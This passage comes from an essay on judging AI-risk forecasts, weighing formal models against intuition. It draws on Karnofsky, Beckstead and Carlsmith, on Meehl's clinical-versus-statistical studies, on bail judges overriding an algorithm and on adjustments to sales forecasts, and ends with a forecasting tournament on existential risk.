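A donor troubled by the $125 grant could use this method to restore consistency by deciding that "one in a million" was wishful thinking, by accepting the price, or by dropping the principle that a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people is worth as much as saving 8,000 for certain. The donor is supposed to keep adjusting until all the beliefs fit together, but the method doesn't specify which belief should change, and two careful people who start from different judgements may reach different conclusions.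 An Encyclopedia.com article also titled *Reflective Equilibrium* sets out one interpretation of Goodman, on which mutual adjustment is the best anyone can do and the standing of the resulting beliefs remains an open question.

A forecaster's model and intuition can agree perfectly and both be wrong, especially if the forecaster adjusted the inputs until the output felt right. This is more of a problem for factual intuitions than for moral ones. To guard against a similar circularity in ethics, the philosopher Norman Daniels proposed that a background theory lends a principle extra support only if the theory rests on different judgements from those that already support the principle.

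### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky's 2011 argument for shrinkage applied to one estimate at a time. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he defended a broader distrust of long calculations. A sequence thinker builds a single model of the world, makes a best guess at each part and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker considers a decision from several perspectives, some as crude as "plans like this tend to go badly", and sees which option looks best from each. The cluster thinker gives more weight to robust perspectives, by which Karnofsky means roughly those whose conclusions would survive more information and better thinking.

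His example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker starts by estimating lives saved per dollar for each. They halve the vaccine estimate because the evidence may be overstated, and halve it again because the charity may be badly run. They cut the space estimate by 95% for its speculative inputs, then by 75% for possible incompetence, by 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccine charity, and by 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. This leaves a quarter of the vaccine estimate and 1/8,000 of the space estimate. The sequence thinker still favours the space charity if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which is quite possible when that estimate counts everyone who might ever live in space.

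The cluster thinker considers the same facts but limits the weight of any uncertain argument. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times better. The cluster thinker then chooses vaccines because of expert opinion and track record.

The stranger the action an argument recommends, the more robust cluster thinkers often need the argument to be before they take it seriously. Karnofsky calls this regression to normality. They can apply it by including "conventional wisdom is correct" among the perspectives they weigh.

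Karnofsky's main objection to long chains of reasoning is that one badly wrong estimate can invalidate the conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions that must hold for cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later) to be worth signing up for, and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. If each were 65% likely, all ten would hold about once in 75 cases. If one really had a probability of 1 in 100,000, all ten would hold about once in 5 million cases. Omitting an unlikely condition would cause the same error. Karnofsky expects such mistakes mostly to make unusual plans look better than they are, so correcting them should usually favour ordinary behaviour.

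That is a good argument about plans, which need every step to work, but it is less clear for forecasts of catastrophe. A modeller who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one route to disaster will get an estimate that is too high if they forget a necessary condition, and too low if they forget another route.

Karnofsky also doubts that people can correct their own reasoning by discounting its conclusions. If a drunk person calculates that jumping from a height has a high expected value, discounting the estimate for drunkenness offers little protection, because they choose the discount while drunk. A fixed limit on the weight given to strange arguments works regardless of what the argument is. He adds that successful forecasting systems combine several models and keep any one from dominating. If one model differed from the rest by a factor of 10 billion, the system's designers would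 look for a coding error.

### Where a limit on uncertain arguments fails

Several readers of Karnofsky's post objected to the limit. Robert Wiblin imagined people who think the solar system is all there is. They rate a space-colonisation charity five out of five for potential impact, but overall they still rank it below a charity that helps people now. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought, but the decision stays the same because the space charity already has full marks. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking gets more decisions right but fails when the stakes are highest, which could make the average result worse. Karnofsky disagreed, partly because the drunk's decision to jump looks irrational by any standard, including expected value.

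Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, raised an objection more relevant to catastrophes. Suppose several well-supported but minor considerations, such as politeness and company policy, favour an action, and the only argument against it is that someone can imagine how it might cause a nuclear meltdown. Beckstead wanted a decision procedure that lets the possible meltdown outweigh the other considerations. A limit on uncertain arguments therefore needs an exception for plausible disasters. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether an AI catastrophe is plausible enough to qualify.

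Carl Shulman suggested correcting the comparison between causes instead of limiting its result. In his view, enormous differences often arise because an analyst counts effects on future generations for one cause and ignores them for another. If the analyst makes the most ambitious plausible case for each, the gap should shrink considerably.

Karnofsky believes the world needs more sequence thinking even more than it needs more cluster thinking. He at first dismissed several ideas as naive chains of logic, including some effective altruists' concerns about global catastrophic risks. He later came to think these ideas were extremely important and realised he had underestimated how carefully their supporters had investigated the inputs. He also thinks sequence thinking leads to deeper understanding, including the ability to predict well in radically unfamiliar conditions, where patterns from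 familiar cases are of little use. That counts in favour of models of advanced AI, at least once people have tested them thoroughly.

He explores with sequence thinking and makes the final choice with cluster thinking. He claims that cluster thinking produces better decisions, which is different from producing more accurate beliefs. For example, a cluster thinker can choose vaccines without forming a view on how likely space colonisation is. His argument therefore gives a donor a reason not to act on a model, but it gives a forecaster much less reason to change the model's date for automated coding.

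### Common sense as a starting point

In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), Beckstead recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. He argues for judging trustworthiness by signs that most people accept, such as academic or business success, because otherwise people will pick those who share their blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggests the top tenth of graduates from universities of Ivy League standard.

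He calls this a prior because it is where a person should start and because it covers how to respond to new evidence. Someone with unusual information can end up disagreeing with almost everyone, provided the coalition would also have found that information convincing. He suggests testing an unconventional view by trying to persuade people in the coalition of it.

Beckstead pays more attention to what people conclude than to the reasons they give, because people can know things they cannot explain. For example, villagers in Java treated children with night blindness by dropping juice from lightly roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. Alfred Sommer and his colleagues, who were studying the condition, could not see how this would work until they watched it. After the drops, the villagers fed the child the rest of the liver, which contained the vitamin A the child needed, though they did not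 consider the meal part of the treatment. A scientist who judged the remedy by its stated mechanism would have rejected something that worked.

But it worked because families had tried it on many children over a long time. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on transformative AI as a whole, but common sense may contain unwritten knowledge about parts of the problem, such as how slowly organisations adopt new tools or how often engineering projects run late.

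Beckstead claims only that common sense is more reliable than most individuals' private standards, so he isn't troubled by the objection that it is often wrong. A harder problem is deciding whose common sense to consult. A commenter on *Common sense as a prior* gave the example of the film studios that backed Blu-ray over a rival format because of its copy protection, which one analyst expected to last ten years. Someone broke it within a month of the first protected discs going on sale. Beckstead guessed that, by common sense, the executives should have deferred to cryptographers if they could find out what cryptographers thought.

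Similarly, someone starting from expert opinion on AI might use the surveyed AI researchers' median of 5%. They would then need an argument to move either down to one in a million or up to 50%. Beckstead considers his approach weakest where betting against common sense has a large upside and little downside, and where the bettor will soon learn the result.

### Surprised by what he expected

In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith argues against relying on gut feelings about AI, drawing largely on his own mistakes. He had followed the research on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers use more computing power and data, and he expected language models to keep getting better quickly. Yet part of him was still surprised when he first tried one of the latest models, because his gut feelings didn't reflect what he already knew.

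Carlsmith noticed the same thing when researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated environment resembling the game The Sims, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. He had spent some time on the argument that people may be living in a computer simulation, and seeing a picture of the characters made him more inclined to believe it. But a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he hadn't doubted it, so he learned almost nothing new from the picture.

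These examples are good evidence that feelings can lag behind what a person already knows about AI's abilities. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, which, unlike capable AI, has not arrived. They are also one person's recollections. Carlsmith himself mentions cases that went the other way, in which AI reached a milestone people had expected to find frightening, such as winning at chess, but the milestone revealed less than they had thought.

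### Limits on changing one's mind

Carlsmith's more general argument uses the rule that a person's current probability for a claim must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. The direction of the next change can still be predictable. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect to become surer after opening the newspaper, though the 1% chance of a large fall in confidence balances the 99% chance of a small rise.

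Writing soon after the release of GPT-4, Carlsmith imagined a person who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". This person would put the probability of AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If they say 10% today because GPT-6 feels remote, their beliefs are inconsistent, and in principle someone could exploit this. Suppose the person guesses now that a scary-smart GPT-6 would raise their estimate to only 20%. They expect that, if that model appears, they will value a ticket paying $100 in a catastrophe at $20, so they would agree now to sell it for $30 at that point. When the model does appear, they value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

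The same rule limits how often large changes can happen. Suppose a person puts the probability of catastrophe at 1%, and let q be the chance that this figure ever reaches 10%. If we stop tracking the figure when it first reaches 10%, those cases contribute at least q × 10% to the average. The average must be 1%, so q can be at most 10%. In general, the chance that a probability will ever grow x-fold is at most 1/x.

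This rule is demanding for people who give very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in 5 million. Anyone who holds that view should think there is at most a 0.01% chance that their estimate will ever reach 0.2%. A person who dismisses AI risk today but would take it seriously after, say, a paper in *Nature* has to believe that such a paper is very unlikely. The rule also applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever drop to 99%.

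Carlsmith's earlier estimate failed this kind of check. He had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these figures implied that if such AI arrived, he would be about 92% confident of survival. He expected to be more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

Some predictable rises in worry are legitimate. In an example Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. The sign will probably be absent, which would raise the risk to 10%, even though the passengers will probably be fine. An AI sceptic can likewise expect to worry somewhat more as powerful AI gets closer, but a jump from 8% to 50% would need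 surprising evidence about how dangerous that AI is.

Frequent swings are harder to justify. Carlsmith admits that his level of concern varies from day to day. A reader of the essay calculated that, for someone who updates rationally, a move from 20% to 30% can be at most two-thirds likely, and a move back at most seven-eighths likely. Ten such round trips have at most a 0.5% chance of happening. Grace thinks these swings happen because people can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once. If so, a written model has the advantage of including the same considerations every day.

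### Carlsmith's own warnings

The averaging rule can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but not which of them to change. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that once they are on the plane, they will think a crash is much more likely than they do now. They shouldn't raise their estimate in advance, because their later judgement will be worse. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call.

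He also tells readers to be "more-than-usually wary" of anyone who questions their gut, himself included, since people sometimes dismiss gut feelings to get past someone's defences. Very small probabilities need particular caution. Someone asked for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. Under the averaging rule, such a change should almost never happen, but here it only shows that the person never had a precise probability. And someone who decides that an old estimate was badly wrong should correct it, even if that makes their past self look like a poor Bayesian.

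Bringing feelings into line with a model can also do harm. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, one of Carlsmith's readers describes becoming depressed, losing motivation and thinking less clearly after he came to feel both his own mortality and his beliefs about AI risk. His views on AI safety improved somewhat, but he judged that the harm outweighed the gain. He was already good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, and he mentions a history of obsessive-compulsive disorder that made him more vulnerable than most. Carlsmith replied that how to handle one's feelings in practice is a separate question from how much evidence they provide. A person can therefore accept a model's forecast and act on it without trying to feel it.

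### Large numbers and compounding growth

Feelings respond poorly to scale, a bias psychologists call scope insensitivity. A risk reduction of one in a million and one of one in a billion both feel like almost nothing, although the first is worth a thousand times as much. Karnofsky considers sequence thinking a good antidote because it puts every factor into a single framework, although he doubts that scope insensitivity is the greatest danger in choosing where to give. Beckstead reports that people readily accept that they have this bias once someone points it out. If so, common sense can correct the mistake when a model exposes it.

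Growth by repeated doubling is hard to judge by feel because most of the change comes late. In Kokotajlo's calculation, the gain from AI coding assistance grows from 1 to 19 in 21 months. Halfway through, it has reached only about 4.4, and more than four-fifths of the increase remains. Someone who assumed that growth would continue at the average pace of the first ten months would greatly underestimate the final figure.

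A calculation can still use the wrong growth rate, and compounding magnifies the error. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Another of Carlsmith's readers remembered people arguing that, at this pace, a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so the trend would have to break and AI progress would stall. The true doubling time was probably between six and ten months. Over seven years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies computation by about 27 million, while doubling every six to ten months multiplies it by between about 340 and 16,000. Common sense was right that the extrapolation couldn't continue, but the people who then predicted a stall were wrong because they had trusted the 3.4-month estimate.

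### Errors that other people can find

Readers caught the errors in Smith and Winkler's simulation and in Amodei's notes because they could see the numbers. Karnofsky published a formal version of his argument alongside his post defending cluster thinking, and Owen Cotton-Barratt likewise pointed out that its worked example confused the expected value with the median. Karnofsky concedes that the heuristics behind his judgements are hard to put into words and harder for others to criticise. He thinks GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates have been more useful for exposing disagreements than for ranking charities.

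Critics have less to examine in an intuitive judgement than in a formal model. Helen Toner noted in reply to Karnofsky that someone weighing many half-conscious considerations looks much like someone rationalising, because both respond to a refuted argument by producing another. Karnofsky agreed that the two are often hard to tell apart and said he had mistaken each for the other.

The corresponding danger with models is that people may trust a guess more than they should when it is expressed as a number. Many of the most important inputs in a speculative model are intuitions, and Karnofsky observes that a modeller can often reach whatever conclusion they like by choosing them. He is not convinced that an intuition about one obscure input, such as the value of colonising space, is any better than an intuition about the whole decision. Readers can examine the stated inputs, but they may not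 notice what the modeller left out. A reader's failure to find a mistake also doesn't prove much. Beckstead points out that a brilliant creationist could out-argue an ordinary high-school student, who should still hardly change their mind about evolution. A reader who faces a skilled modeller alone is in a similar position. Publication helps when capable people who want the model to fail have searched it for flaws.

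### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some people who distrust models of AI risk conclude that the risk must be small. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) criticises the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog *Marginal Revolution*, for this step. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that society should go ahead. Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that "it'll be fine" because nobody has any idea what will happen.

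Alexander considers several ways to defend the argument and tests them on an imaginary alien starship, 100 miles long, approaching Earth. One defense is that new things almost never wipe out humanity, so the risk is low unless someone shows otherwise. But there is no record of past starships to compare this one with. For AI, one person can cite a hundred major inventions that didn't kill everyone, while another can cite the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species descended from an earlier one and, according to Alexander, replaced it every time. The two comparisons suggest risks near 0% and near 100%, and choosing between them takes as much argument as the original question.

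Another argument for a low estimate is that extinction is one of a hundred possible futures and so has a probability of about 1%. This assumes that all hundred are equally likely, and it lets anyone lower the estimate by thinking up more harmless futures. Alexander proposes that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Applied to three outcomes of which only one can happen, this rule gives probabilities that add up to 150%, so ignorance alone doesn't justify a high estimate any more than a low one.

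*Probing the Improbable* gives a formula in which doubt about a model moves a person's estimate towards what they would believe if the model were unsound. They need reasons for that belief too.

Cowen also argued that people who keep reasoning about AI from first principles may talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how the world might end than how it would survive. Alexander's objections do not refute this point. Cowen is describing a bias in how people build models, whereas Carlsmith's essay describes one in how people feel about them. Modellers can guard against the bias Cowen describes by setting out the routes to safety in as much detail as the routes to disaster.

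Karnofsky does not commit the fallacy when he argues for regression to normality. He says that cluster thinking doesn't turn uncertain probabilities into very low ones, and he demands stronger arguments only for stranger actions. With AI, though, people disagree about which action is strange. Someone who thinks it is normal for companies to keep building more capable systems would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants them to stop, while someone who thinks it is normal for humans to be the most capable thinkers on Earth would put it on the companies.

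## What happens when people override formulas

Since the 1920s, researchers have compared predictions by trained people with predictions from formulas, on questions such as which prisoners will reoffend and how much of a product will sell. These studies are the best record of what happens when a person's prediction differs from a formula's and the outcome later becomes known, though none of them is about forecasting AI.

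### Experts against simple formulas

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes one of the earliest comparisons between a formula and expert judgment. The sociologist Ernest Burgess picked 21 factors that seemed related to whether a prisoner would break parole, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the scores. In 1928 he compared the totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using records of 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board.

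| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess's formula | 86% | 51% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the formula gave a prediction for every man.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected such studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He insisted that the person and the formula start from the same information and differ only in how they combine it. He called it clinical prediction when a specialist weighs the information in their head. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl also count judgements reached through group discussion at case conferences as clinical. Meehl found that the statistical rules were seldom worse than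 the specialists and often much better.

*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 such studies by Grove and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. By Recht's summary, the formulas were clearly better in 46% of the comparisons, about equal in 48%, and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. Other ways of analysing the same studies put the formulas' share as low as 33% and the people's as high as 16%. A second meta-analysis, from 2006, covered 48 predictions and favoured the formulas in 52% and the people in 10%. Formulas therefore usually do modestly better than people or about as well, and when the two are equal, the formula is still preferable if it costs less to use.

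Recht thinks this result follows almost automatically from the rules of the contest. Take all the cases with the same recorded data, and let q be the share of them in which the event happens. Suppose a forecaster gives every case in the group the probability p, and the score is the squared error, so that lower is better. The average score is then:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q, so the best forecast is the group's rate. If 30% of a group reoffend, a forecast of 30% for everyone scores 0.21. A psychiatrist who says 10% for some and 50% for others, with no information to tell them apart, scores 0.25.

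Nobody knows q in advance, so the formula has to use the rate among past cases. This works only if new cases resemble old ones, and Recht notes that these formulas often lose accuracy quickly as the population changes. If the new outcomes are completely unlike past ones, he writes, the clinician and the actuary are both stuck. Comparing clinicians with formulas also requires a short list of possible outcomes and a score averaged over many cases. Meehl himself thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

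### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known reason for overriding a formula. In his example, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table doesn't account for broken legs, so anyone who knows about the injury will be right to put the chance of his going near zero.

A broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because it is a specific fact that other people can check, and everyone understands how it affects trips to the cinema. A friend's feeling that Glotz is in an odd mood this week is a much weaker reason.

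Meehl accepted that people sometimes notice things a formula leaves out, but replied that someone should count how often their overrides are right. For a yes-or-no prediction, either the formula or the override is right, so overriding helps only if the overrides are right more than half the time. That is hard when the formula is right in 90% of cases. Suppose a table predicts that someone will go to the cinema every Friday, and is right on 90 Fridays out of 100. A friend overrides it eight times, correctly on three Fridays and wrongly on five. The friend has spotted three real exceptions, and will probably remember them, but has reduced the total from 90 to 88. A friend who overrode the table only for injuries and hospital stays might do so twice, correctly both times, and raise the total to 92.

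Meehl would also test a clinician's feeling of being surer than usual by looking up how often that clinician had been right when feeling that way. This is why he wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word".

### Bail judges and their algorithm

In Meehl's contests, the person and the formula work separately. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic US city and decided whether to release defendants before trial. The law gave them a single aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) low.

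The 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm added up points for factors such as age and previous convictions, and recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report also contained facts the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless.

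A judge might override the algorithm only because she wants to release more people, and such an override is no evidence of how well she predicts misconduct. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

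The researchers could not look this up, because some of the low-scoring defendants were in jail on the judge's orders, and nobody knows what a jailed person would have done if free. But the court assigned judges by a rota, so judges working comparable shifts saw similar defendants. If one judge released everyone below a certain risk score, the researchers could observe the misconduct rate for that whole group. Where no judge was that lenient, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, fitted a line and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. For all defendants, this gave a misconduct rate of 14.7%. They repeated the step at other cutoffs to work out how the algorithm would have done at every release rate in the sample.

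By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although the standard error is 14 percentage points. Of the defendants judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with the estimated 14.7% for all defendants. If those figures are right, the defendants judges jailed were on average less risky than those they released.

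These results depend on the fitted lines. When the researchers relied less on those lines and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges might also care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, so the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society and found that 91% of judges did worse.

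### The judges who did better

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Their success doesn't appear to be luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. Estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the 10% exactly, so to learn what good judges had in common, Angelova and colleagues looked for differences between the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm and all the others.

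The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political affiliation and having a law degree made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in. Police work was the only background that did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

To find where the difference came from, the researchers trained a program to imitate each group's decisions, using only the information available to the original algorithm. The two imitations performed almost identically, but the stronger judges did better than their imitation, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Both groups therefore handled the algorithm's information in much the same way and differed in how they used everything else.

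The weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more lenient towards defendants whose reports noted aggravating factors, such as a threat to the community, though these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on demographic facts such as race.

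Vivid events also affected the weaker judges more. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime, the weaker judges cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Such a case had almost no bearing on the next, unrelated defendant. An alarming demonstration of a new AI system could likewise raise someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, even if they had expected the demonstration, as Carlsmith found with his own reactions.

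The good judges show that a person working with a formula can beat the formula alone, but they are weak evidence that anyone else should trust their own overrides. They were a small minority, and neither confidence nor seniority would have identified them. The algorithm was also a simple points system. When the researchers compared the judges with a more sophisticated algorithm, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

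Studies in other fields mostly agree. Hiring managers who often overrule a job test end up with worse hires, according to research that Angelova and colleagues cite. When doctors depart from guidelines for a common heart-rhythm disorder, the patient's circumstances usually don't justify it. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know when an exception makes sense.

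### Adjusting sales forecasts

Companies often forecast demand with software and then let staff adjust the figure. The staff may know something the software doesn't, such as that a promotion is coming, an advantage Meehl's clinicians lacked. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the four, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

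*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes the same companies in more detail. Staff adjusted 75% of forecasts on average, and 91% at a food manufacturer. Many changes were tiny, as if the forecasters wanted to show that they were still doing their job. The adjustments reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 points, excluding the fourth company, a retailer.

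Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large adjustments did better because most forecasters make them only when they have reliable information. A forecaster whose large change goes wrong will have to answer to senior managers. Upward adjustments were less accurate because of optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged. In more than a third of them, the forecaster raised a figure that was already too high. If the three companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the improvement would have been more than 20 points.

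The staff could nearly always explain their adjustments. One said that sales had jumped because customers were stocking up before a price rise. Customers had not stocked up before the previous year's price rise, and the explanation given was high interest rates. A person who can explain any movement afterwards will see a broken leg in many ordinary fluctuations. Writing down the reason for each adjustment at the time would expose this habit. In a separate survey, 69% of firms claimed to do this, but none of the four companies did it effectively.

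At the retailer, upward adjustments appeared to make forecasts much worse, raising the average error from 32% to 65%. But the staff were estimating a level that sales would rarely exceed, rather than the most likely sales, so that the shops wouldn't run out of stock, and they called this a forecast. The same confusion can arise with AI models. Someone who "corrects" a median date for automated coding to an earlier one may be stating the date by which they would want safeguards in place, which is sensible to estimate but is a different quantity from the median.

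The case for adjusting looks weaker in a larger analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning*, by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets. It pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only around half of the products. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a 2024 talk on these data, Fildes and Goodwin reported that downward changes again did better than upward ones. They also found that forecasters made poor use of relevant information and seemed to respond to irrelevant factors.

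### Why people reject formulas, and why they accept them

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do given their applications. Participants could earn money for accuracy and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on human judgement, usually their own. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts and the results were much less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecasts. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts a little. This may partly explain the appeal of the tiny adjustments at the food manufacturer.

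Logg, Minson and Moore reported an apparently opposite result in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then revised them after receiving advice. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The preference weakened when the choice was between an algorithm and their own judgement. National security professionals, who make forecasts as part of their work, relied less on the algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

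The two sets of experiments are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and most of the aversion Dietvorst found appeared after people had. A reader may therefore trust a new AI risk model too much at first, and may dismiss it too completely after its first visible error, although a single error is weak evidence about whether the reader's own guess would have been closer. Neither reaction depends much on how accurate the model is compared with the alternative.

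### When experience produces good intuition

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for skilled intuition. The setting must be predictable, and the person must have had a chance to learn its regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. These conditions explain why a nurse's hunch about an infection can be excellent while a psychiatrist's hunch about parole is poor.

A predictable setting can still involve a lot of luck. In poker, the odds don't change, so good players develop skill even though they lose many hands. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists and court judges. The bail study fits this pattern. Judges rarely learn what happened to a particular defendant, and they never learn what detained defendants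 would have done if released.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was proud of his ability to tell which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, and every case seemed to confirm his intuition.

People can have skilled intuitions about one part of their job and poor ones about another, without noticing the difference. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. An engineer who has trained hundreds of AI models may be very good at sensing that a training run is about to fail, because each run quickly gave a result to learn from. The same engineer has had no such feedback on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but may feel just as confident about it.

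### What carries over to AI risk

The formulas that Meehl and his successors studied got their advantage from past outcomes, so the results do not establish that people should defer to AI risk models. Burgess could look up what had happened to earlier parolees, and the bail algorithm's designers tested it on thousands of defendants from the same city. Kahneman and Klein list what a good formula needs, including a set of similar cases, a measurable outcome, and little risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. A model of AI catastrophe has no similar cases to draw on, and a takeoff model is about changing conditions. In Recht's derivation, the best forecast is the rate q for cases with the same data, and nobody has a table of past cases that gives q for these questions.

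This doesn't favour intuition, because nobody has practised on arrivals of transformative AI either. Models and intuition both lack what made them trustworthy elsewhere, so the studies can't show whether a particular AI risk model deserves more trust than a particular person's doubts about it.

Some of the findings don't depend on data about past outcomes. The program that imitated the weaker bail judges was trained only on their decisions, not on which defendants went on to misconduct, yet it did better than the judges. It applied their usual approach every time, without their erratic reactions to a missing phone number or the previous day's news. Forecasters who write a model of their own views on AI might benefit in the same way, although the model would repeat any mistake they make consistently.

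The broken-leg test also applies to models of AI risk. Suppose a timeline model extrapolates the growth of computing power, and an earthquake then halts production at the factories that make most advanced chips. The earthquake counts as a broken leg because it is public knowledge, the model has no input for it, and it clearly pushes the date later. Lifland's allowance for shortages of training data, which his group's model did not represent, is a weaker example because people disagree about how much such shortages matter. A feeling that the model's date is too soon is closer to the clinician's "this one is different". It may be right, but other people have no way to check it.

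The success of large adjustments in the supply-chain companies is less likely to carry over to AI risk. Fildes and Goodwin attribute it to the fear of being visibly wrong, and a sales forecaster finds out within months whether they were. Someone who moves the date of an AI catastrophe by 20 years may never have to answer for it, so the size of the change isn't evidence that they had a good reason. Wishful thinking also biases people in a less obvious direction than it does in a sales office. An employee of an AI company might hope for early dates and a frightened reader for late ones, and each would do well to be strictest with adjustments toward the dates they want.

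Meehl asked the clinician how often they had been right in the past when they felt this way. No one can answer that about transformative AI, but people can answer it for shorter-range predictions, such as an AI system's score on a test a year ahead, if they wrote down both the model's forecast and their own before the result came in.

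## How well human judgement has predicted AI progress

Several groups have written down dated, numerical forecasts of AI progress, and researchers have graded them against what happened.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, most of whom had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in an earlier tournament on geopolitics. The questions ranged from AI test scores a few years ahead to the probability of human extinction by 2100.

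According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups differed most about AI. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they tried paying bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted the other participants' forecasts well. Few people changed their minds despite the bonuses. Some participants later blamed the format. One doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex questions, and another recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting their own reasoning by then.

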